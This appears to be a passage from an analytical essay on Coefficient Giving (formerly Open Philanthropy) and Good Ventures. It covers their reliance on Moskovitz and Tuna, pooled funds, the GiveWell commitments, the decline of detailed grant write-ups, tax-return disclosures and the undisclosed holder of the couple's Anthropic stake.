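Habryka had a stake in the matter, since Open Philanthropy had cut funding for all of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong. He also believed that Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' grants, taken together, were harmful, an opinion he expected most readers to reject. But in 2024 Moskovitz partly supported the claim about staff. He trusted Habryka's reading of their feelings over his own and accepted that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. His concession makes some self-censorship likely, though it does not show how many grants were lost.

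Moskovitz and Habryka agreed that more donors were needed. Moskovitz had felt that they were starting to appear when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began funding many of the same causes, but FTX collapsed in 2022. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his own attempts to bring in more funders, and Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. They disagreed about where new donors should go. Habryka feared that staff who advised a new donor would still worry about Good Ventures' reputation, and thought a very large donor should set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz hoped that Open Philanthropy could divide causes among several funders.

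### How much other donors give

Other donors have since become more important. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $100 million of the money it directed in 2024, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $200 million for 2025. The letter puts the total directed in 2025 at over $1 billion, more than 50 percent above the previous year, which implies about $650 million for 2024.

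| Year | Total directed | From other donors | Their share | Left for Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $650 million | Over $100 million | About 15% | About $550 million |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | Over $200 million | About 20% | About $800 million |

The 2024 share matches the figure of about 15 percent that Open Philanthropy gave at the time, though that figure covered money "raised or directed" and so may include pledges for later years. The table also allows a rough estimate of the withdrawal's size. Five percent of $550 million is about $28 million a year, which is small for Good Ventures but large for a field with few other funders.

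Other donors roughly doubled their giving in 2025, adding about $100 million, while Good Ventures added about $250 million. The couple's share of the organisation's giving therefore fell, although it handled much more of their money. At that rate, other donors would take many years to provide half.

Smith reported that by September 2026 Coefficient Giving had given away $7 billion, most of it from Tuna and Moskovitz, and was on track to give $2 billion that year. Other donors would have to provide $400 million, twice as much as in 2025, just to keep their share at a fifth.

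The couple still have plenty of money to give. In the year to June 2024, Good Ventures Foundation took in $1.51 billion, spent $377 million and ended the year with assets of $7.94 billion, according to ProPublica. At that rate of spending, those assets would last about 21 years even with no investment returns or further gifts from the couple.

A much larger change could come from people who own shares in AI companies. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for this money. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come, because Anthropic's donors were individuals making separate decisions. Such gifts could make the organisation rely less on Tuna and Moskovitz and more on how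 well AI companies do.

### Who controls a pooled fund

When Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, it also began turning all its programs into funds that other donors could join. For most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Many outsiders still thought the two were the same organisation. Each fund now has its own page, which lists the contributors who agree to be named.

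Two earlier funds were the model. The Lead Exposure Action Fund, launched in 2024, raised more than $125 million from about a dozen partners, including Good Ventures and the Gates Foundation, to reduce lead poisoning. The Abundance & Growth Fund has more than $120 million to speed up economic growth. Contributors choose the cause, and Coefficient Giving's program officers choose the grants. In its account of 2024, Open Philanthropy presents this as an advantage because program officers can decide quickly and recipients do not have to approach many funders.

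Donors who want more control can take advice without joining a fund. Under Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*, they receive monthly, quarterly or yearly recommendations and either pay recipients themselves or have Coefficient Giving handle payment and reporting. Liz Givens, Coefficient Giving's director of partnerships, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its partners tend to be individuals with large ambitions who do not want to build a foundation or a big team.

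Pooled funds can therefore give staff more freedom over individual grants, but less over the balance between causes. Money a donor gives to reduce lead poisoning cannot go to AI safety, even if staff think it would do more good there. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving said it was comfortable with a split between funds that differed from the one it would choose.

Good Ventures could cancel out some of these choices. Suppose it planned to spend $20 million on lead, and another donor then gave $10 million to the same cause. Good Ventures could cut its contribution to $10 million and move the rest to AI safety. Total spending on lead would stay at $20 million, and the other donor would in effect have paid for AI safety. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy had no clear rules for such cases beyond telling donors about the risk and any safeguards that applied. The largest contributor has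 the most room to make such adjustments, so its influence doesn't fall dollar for dollar as other donors give more.

The share of money from outside donors can also vary widely between causes. The two biggest early funds were for lead exposure and economic growth, while Berger's warning in 2024 was mainly about catastrophic risks. Other donors could provide a fifth of the total even if some fields still relied almost entirely on Good Ventures.

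### The commitments to GiveWell

Good Ventures' power to expand a cause is much easier to see than its power to leave one. Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2024. For 2026, Coefficient Giving first set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations, then raised this to $1 billion in July. On 30 November 2026 it added $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main work in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028.

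Together the commitments average $1.5 billion a year from 2026 to 2028. In 2025, GiveWell committed $418 million in grants from all its donors, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell will therefore also depend much more on the same couple.

The increase follows from the couple's long-held wish to spend faster, for which Reid gives two arguments. First, Coefficient Giving expects far more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others. That will make the best opportunities harder to find, so a dollar should save more lives now. Second, charities need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use larger sums well. Reid accepts that the extra money will make GiveWell's average additional grant less cost-effective, but still expects good opportunities to exceed the available funding.

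These are reasonable arguments for giving sooner, but they depend on a forecast of how much other people will give. If the new donors do not appear, charities that expanded to prepare for them could face a shortfall after 2028. The money also takes time to reach charities. By the end of November 2026, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 grants on GiveWell's advice that year, worth $373.4 million, little more than a third of the $1 billion.

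The couple mainly influences how much of these billions is given and when, while GiveWell's researchers select the programs. GiveWell plans to spend part of the malaria money through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programs, and will support only work that meets its own cost-effectiveness standard.

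## What is published: grant write-ups, the grants database and the Anthropic shares

GiveWell publishes the evidence behind its recommendations so that any donor can check them. Open Philanthropy, which began inside GiveWell, did much the same until September 2016, writing in depth about most of its grants, including its reservations about them. Staff could keep a grant's page short to save time, or because the recipient was uncomfortable with what staff wanted to publish. Open Philanthropy wanted to allow this without making a short page seem extremely unusual.

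In a post first published on GiveWell's blog, Open Philanthropy explained that a page often took weeks or months to go from draft to publication. For most pages, a staff member who had not worked on the text checked its statements, and recipients could comment on anything that concerned them. Open Philanthropy argued that the effort was worthwhile because writing for the public made staff examine their own thinking, and readers could follow the links and footnotes to the basis of any claim they doubted. But it also said it would seriously consider giving transparency less emphasis if it could do more good that way.

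### The 2016 change

Karnofsky ended the default on 16 September 2016. He wrote in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) that explaining nearly every decision suited GiveWell, which exists to advise the public. Open Philanthropy's mission was to give as effectively as it could and share what it learned, and he thought it could do that without explaining each grant.

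Karnofsky's main reason was that the grants had become harder to explain. Open Philanthropy had hired specialists and relied on the private views of outside experts, so staff often had reasons they could not explain briefly. Two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken more than 70 hours of his time and still gave only a broad outline of the case. Because the public could not see the whole argument, public comments were rarely useful, and most helpful criticism came from people who already knew the field.

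Publishing could also do harm. Opponents of a policy campaign could use a write-up to anticipate the recipient's next move, and some might harass staff. Readers might misunderstand the reasoning and think less of Open Philanthropy as a result. On AI, Karnofsky worried that some people would see the organisation as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others as obsessed with technology.

Program officers used to write one document for both their colleagues and the public. By 2016 they wrote only the internal case, and other staff prepared a separate public text. This gave the officers more time for grants, but the public version took extra work and no longer had any internal use.

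The risks Karnofsky described justify silence about some grants, but they are a weaker reason for changing the default, because the old policy already allowed exceptions. The time required is a concern for more grants, though part of it came from Open Philanthropy's own decision to separate the two documents. Readers offered few useful comments partly because they could see so little.

The change also weakened readers' ability to spot-check grants, which the earlier post had described as valuable. Karnofsky planned to write up grants that were representative of the organisation's thinking or especially interesting. That is a sensible way to teach other donors, but because Open Philanthropy chose which grants to write up after 2016, readers could not pick their own examples to check whether ordinary grants were well reasoned.

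Karnofsky promised to keep publishing the grants database, a page on each focus area, annual reviews, posts about major changes of mind and notes from some conversations. Open Philanthropy would still write in detail about "many" grants, or "some" according to a notice on the old policy page. He also began using the word "openness" instead of "transparency", which he thought implied completeness.

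### What the database records

Karnofsky promised that each grant without a detailed write-up would have a database entry with its date, amount and recipient and a link to the relevant focus area. In June 2025 the database still had this basic form, listing each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. One entry recorded $1,647,005 in general support for the London Initiative for Safe AI, and another recorded $400,000 for Animal Justice Canada's campaigns against cages for hens. These fields do not show whether the money came from Good Ventures Foundation, a donor-advised fund or another body.

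Even the basic entry for a grant can be published late. Karnofsky said that staff would generally delay it if the date, amount or recipient might reveal tactics on a contested issue, expose the organisation to harassment or cause a serious misunderstanding that would take a long time to correct. They would publish it once they had found a good way to communicate about the grant. He expected such cases to be rare but set no time limit, and outsiders cannot tell how many entries are being delayed.

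The database also leaves out some grants by design, because it covers a program of grantmaking rather than everything the couple give. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes advised Good Ventures on gifts outside the organisation's focus areas, and Karnofsky considered these gifts beyond the database's scope.

It is hard to tell how many grants are missing from the published database. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, a page on one grant, counts 2,625 other grants by Coefficient Giving, while Open Philanthropy had recommended more than 3,500 by March 2025. The difference of about 900 does not necessarily consist of grants the organisation withheld, because Longterm Wiki's copy may be incomplete and a single entry can combine several grants.

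### Three texts about Redwood Research

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has received support repeatedly, so the pages on its grants show what a reader typically learns. In 2021 Open Philanthropy reported four grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million. The page's two-sentence main text gives the amount and purpose (general support) and describes Redwood as a new institution doing research on AI alignment. According to the page, Nick Beckstead was the grant investigator. He did not write the text, but he and Redwood's staff reviewed it.

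The next grant, in 2022, was for $10.7 million over 18 months, and Open Philanthropy again published the amount, the purpose and one sentence about Redwood's work. In 2023 it used almost the same words for a grant of $5.3 million, about half as much, and did not explain what Redwood had achieved with the earlier money or why the new grant was smaller.

The amounts can also differ between sites. For the first round of support, Good Ventures listed two grants totalling $8.79 million, $630,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Open Philanthropy probably added two small grants to its page later, and nobody updated the Good Ventures page.

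The $36 million grant to Redwood in November 2025 was larger than all of these together. Another large AI safety grant that autumn gave the research group FAR.AI $28.7 million over three years. Its published text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, is one paragraph long. It is more specific than the Redwood texts and lists what the money would pay for: a larger technical research team, a new internship and fellowship program, and a governance team. But it contains no comparison of FAR.AI with other possible recipients and no mention of doubts.

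Open Philanthropy still explained some grants in full after 2016. The page for its $30 million grant to OpenAI, made six months after Karnofsky's post, set out the case for the grant at length and disclosed personal ties. Staff evidently did not choose which grants to explain by size alone.

### How short the write-ups are

On 17 February 2024, Vasco Grilo, who often writes about effective altruism, counted the paragraphs in the main text of the write-up for the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas (*Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, 2024). He left out headings and routine lines, such as the investigator's name, links to earlier support and notes about changed amounts, and counted a bulleted list as one paragraph.

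The grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars, and their write-ups averaged 2.5 paragraphs. In 23 of the 30 write-ups, the main text was a single paragraph, so the other seven must have averaged more than seven paragraphs each.

Grilo's method probably understates the published reasoning a little, because he did not count explanations on a recipient's own site, or on the separate site for Open Philanthropy's Regranting Challenge, even when the grant page linked to them. Length is also a weak guide to quality. But he chose the largest grants, for which a few hours of writing would be the least effort relative to the money, and most of them still had only one paragraph.

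Grilo compared Open Philanthropy with other funders connected to effective altruism, and a staff member at one of them, EA Funds, objected. Charity Entrepreneurship, which writes an in-depth report on each charity it helps to start, produced perhaps four to eight reports a year. One of the four funds at EA Funds made about 200 grants a year, and it had written fairly detailed explanations when it made only 27 grants in a round. These numbers are a good argument against long write-ups of every grant, but a weaker one against Grilo's proposal, which concerned large grants, such as those of at least $1 million.

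Another commenter had read some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought them good, but feared that if it published them, readers would find mistakes and demand answers, and staff would then spend more time removing small errors than the improvement was worth. The commenter wanted the analyses published, but thought readers would first have to become more forgiving.

Others pointed to GiveWell, which publishes its calculations, has changed them after outside criticism and has kept its good reputation. They also thought staying silent had not protected Open Philanthropy from criticism. People argued fiercely about its funding of Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, when they knew little more than the price and Open Philanthropy had not yet published even a short summary.

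One suggestion was to write five-paragraph summaries, since a mistake in a short summary would more likely concern something that mattered to the decision. Another was to publish parts of the recipient's application, which would take almost no work. Open Philanthropy often couldn't do this because its staff usually write the case for the grant themselves. They could publish an edited version of that case, but removing sensitive material and consulting the recipient would take time.

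Grilo also wanted to know how the organisation weighed human welfare against animal welfare. He estimated that corporate campaigns for chickens were 680 times as cost-effective as the level Open Philanthropy required in global health. His estimate depends on contested judgements about what chickens feel. Longer write-ups of individual grants might not resolve the disagreement, but an explanation of how the organisation divides money between causes could show where its judgements differ from his.

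### Published reasoning in 2026

Coefficient Giving now explains its programs in more detail than most individual grants. Its chief executive's annual letter reports total giving and priorities, and each fund has its own page. Longer posts cover major decisions, such as faster spending on AI safety and commitments to GiveWell.

This is close to what Karnofsky proposed in 2016. A reader can learn why the organisation thinks AI is urgent, how quickly it hopes to spend and how it decided on a few of its grants, but will find it much harder to learn why one research group received $28 million and another received nothing. The public record of larger decisions is also incomplete, since Good Ventures never published a full list of the causes it dropped in 2024.

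### What tax returns add

Tax law requires Good Ventures Foundation to publish some facts that Coefficient Giving can choose to leave out. The foundation's tax return lists payments by recipient, with an amount and a purpose, and investments by class. The returns in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* also show how much faster the foundation has received money than paid it out.

| Year to June | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Assets at year end |
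|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $253 million | $18 million | $0.74 billion |
| 2020 | $1.02 billion | $151 million | $3.34 billion |
| 2022 | $170 million | $344 million | $4.00 billion |
| 2023 | $1.91 billion | $338 million | $5.86 billion |
| 2024 | $801 million | $377 million | $7.94 billion |

From its creation to June 2024, the foundation received about $6.1 billion in contributions and paid out about $1.6 billion for charitable purposes. The rest, plus investment gains, must eventually go to charity, but the couple and their advisers decide when.

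Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 records $2.41 billion in corporate stock, $2.34 billion in other investments and $1.11 billion in bonds, government securities and cash. The foundation received $2.01 billion from selling listed securities that had originally cost $235 million. It owed $25.8 million in tax on its net investment income, at a rate of 1.39 percent. It distributed $338 million that year, above the legal minimum of $197 million.

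The foundation paid its directors nothing. Its largest contractor was Philanthropic Services Corp, a company at the foundation's address, which received $14.4 million for grant administration. Rethink Priorities, which Good Ventures also supported with grants, received $690,000 for consulting.

The return's list of grants includes payments as small as $6,100 and shows which legal entity received the money. A $500,000 grant for Lightcone, for example, went to the Center for Applied Rationality. But its descriptions of each grant's purpose are even shorter than those in the database. The return describes two grants to the Center for AI Safety, totaling $9.2 million, as "general support". The largest AI-related entry, $17.9 million to Georgetown University, gives only the name of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A reader needs the return to see who paid and the database to see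 which program recommended the grant.

The foundation's returns also cover only part of the giving. Coefficient Giving had given away $7 billion by September 2026, of which roughly $4 billion seems to date from before 2025. The foundation had disbursed $1.6 billion by June 2024. An older charity, also called Good Ventures, spent about $500 million before it closed with no assets in October 2018, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures*. Even if all of that went to grants, well over $1 billion of the pre-2025 giving is unaccounted for. Some of it came from other donors, and some may have been promised but not yet paid. The rest must have gone through other bodies, such as the couple's donor-advised fund.

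These returns become public late. The foundation's year ends in June, and its return is due in mid-November, but an extension moves the deadline to the following May. The foundation asked for an extension for the year to June 2023, so the public might have had to wait until May 2024 to see a payment made in July 2022. Outside databases can take longer to publish the returns. In January 2026, the latest return on ProPublica was still for the year to June 2024.

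### The Anthropic shares

This delay matters for the couple's early stake in Anthropic, one of their most sensitive investments. *The New York Times* reported in November 2026 that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, and that their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), so even a small stake could be worth a great deal.

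The couple moved the shares after June 2024, so returns for years ending in that month or earlier cannot show who holds them. If they gave the stake to Good Ventures Foundation, it should first appear in the return for the year to June 2025, which was due by May 2026 with an extension. The foundation must list its stock holdings and large contributors in the return, but Anthropic might not be named if the foundation held the stake through an investment partnership.

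"Nonprofit" could also mean a public charity or a 501(c)(4). These file a different return, whose public copy normally omits donors' names, and they can often report investments by category. A donor-advised fund would be even harder to trace because its host reports the combined holdings of many accounts. The public might therefore never learn the holder's name from a tax return.

The secrecy matters because Coefficient Giving funds many of the groups that study, criticise or investigate AI companies. Suppose the nonprofit plans to sell its Anthropic shares and give the proceeds to such groups. If one of them published a finding that led regulators to delay Anthropic's next model, the share price might fall, and the nonprofit would have less to give. This could influence which work seemed attractive even if the group and its funder acted in good faith. The price can also change for reasons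 unrelated to safety, and Pollard mentions high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia as sources of volatility for the whole sector.

The couple have a good answer to the accusation that they might enrich themselves. A nonprofit cannot pass its profits to its donors, so they no longer gain personally when Anthropic's shares rise. They have also publicly urged Anthropic to slow down, which an investor hoping for a quick profit would not normally do. The watchdogs do not depend on this stake alone, because Good Ventures Foundation already had almost $8 billion in assets in June 2024.

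But a donor can have an interest in a company's success without profiting from it. If the couple advise the nonprofit or sit on its board, a higher share price gives them more money to direct to causes they care about. Public appeals to slow down do not show who votes the shares, whether the nonprofit has already sold some, when it will sell them or how much of the proceeds will go to AI safety. If all the proceeds went to malaria nets, a watchdog would have little reason to worry about the share price.

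There may be good reasons to keep the holder's name private. Nonprofits are already competing for the attention of Anthropic's newly rich employees, and a charity known to hold a large stake would attract many requests. But Coefficient Giving has been open about where the equity from its newer AI and biosecurity investments goes. Publishing the name of the older stake's holder, its directors and its policy on selling and voting the shares would let grantees and readers judge the conflict.
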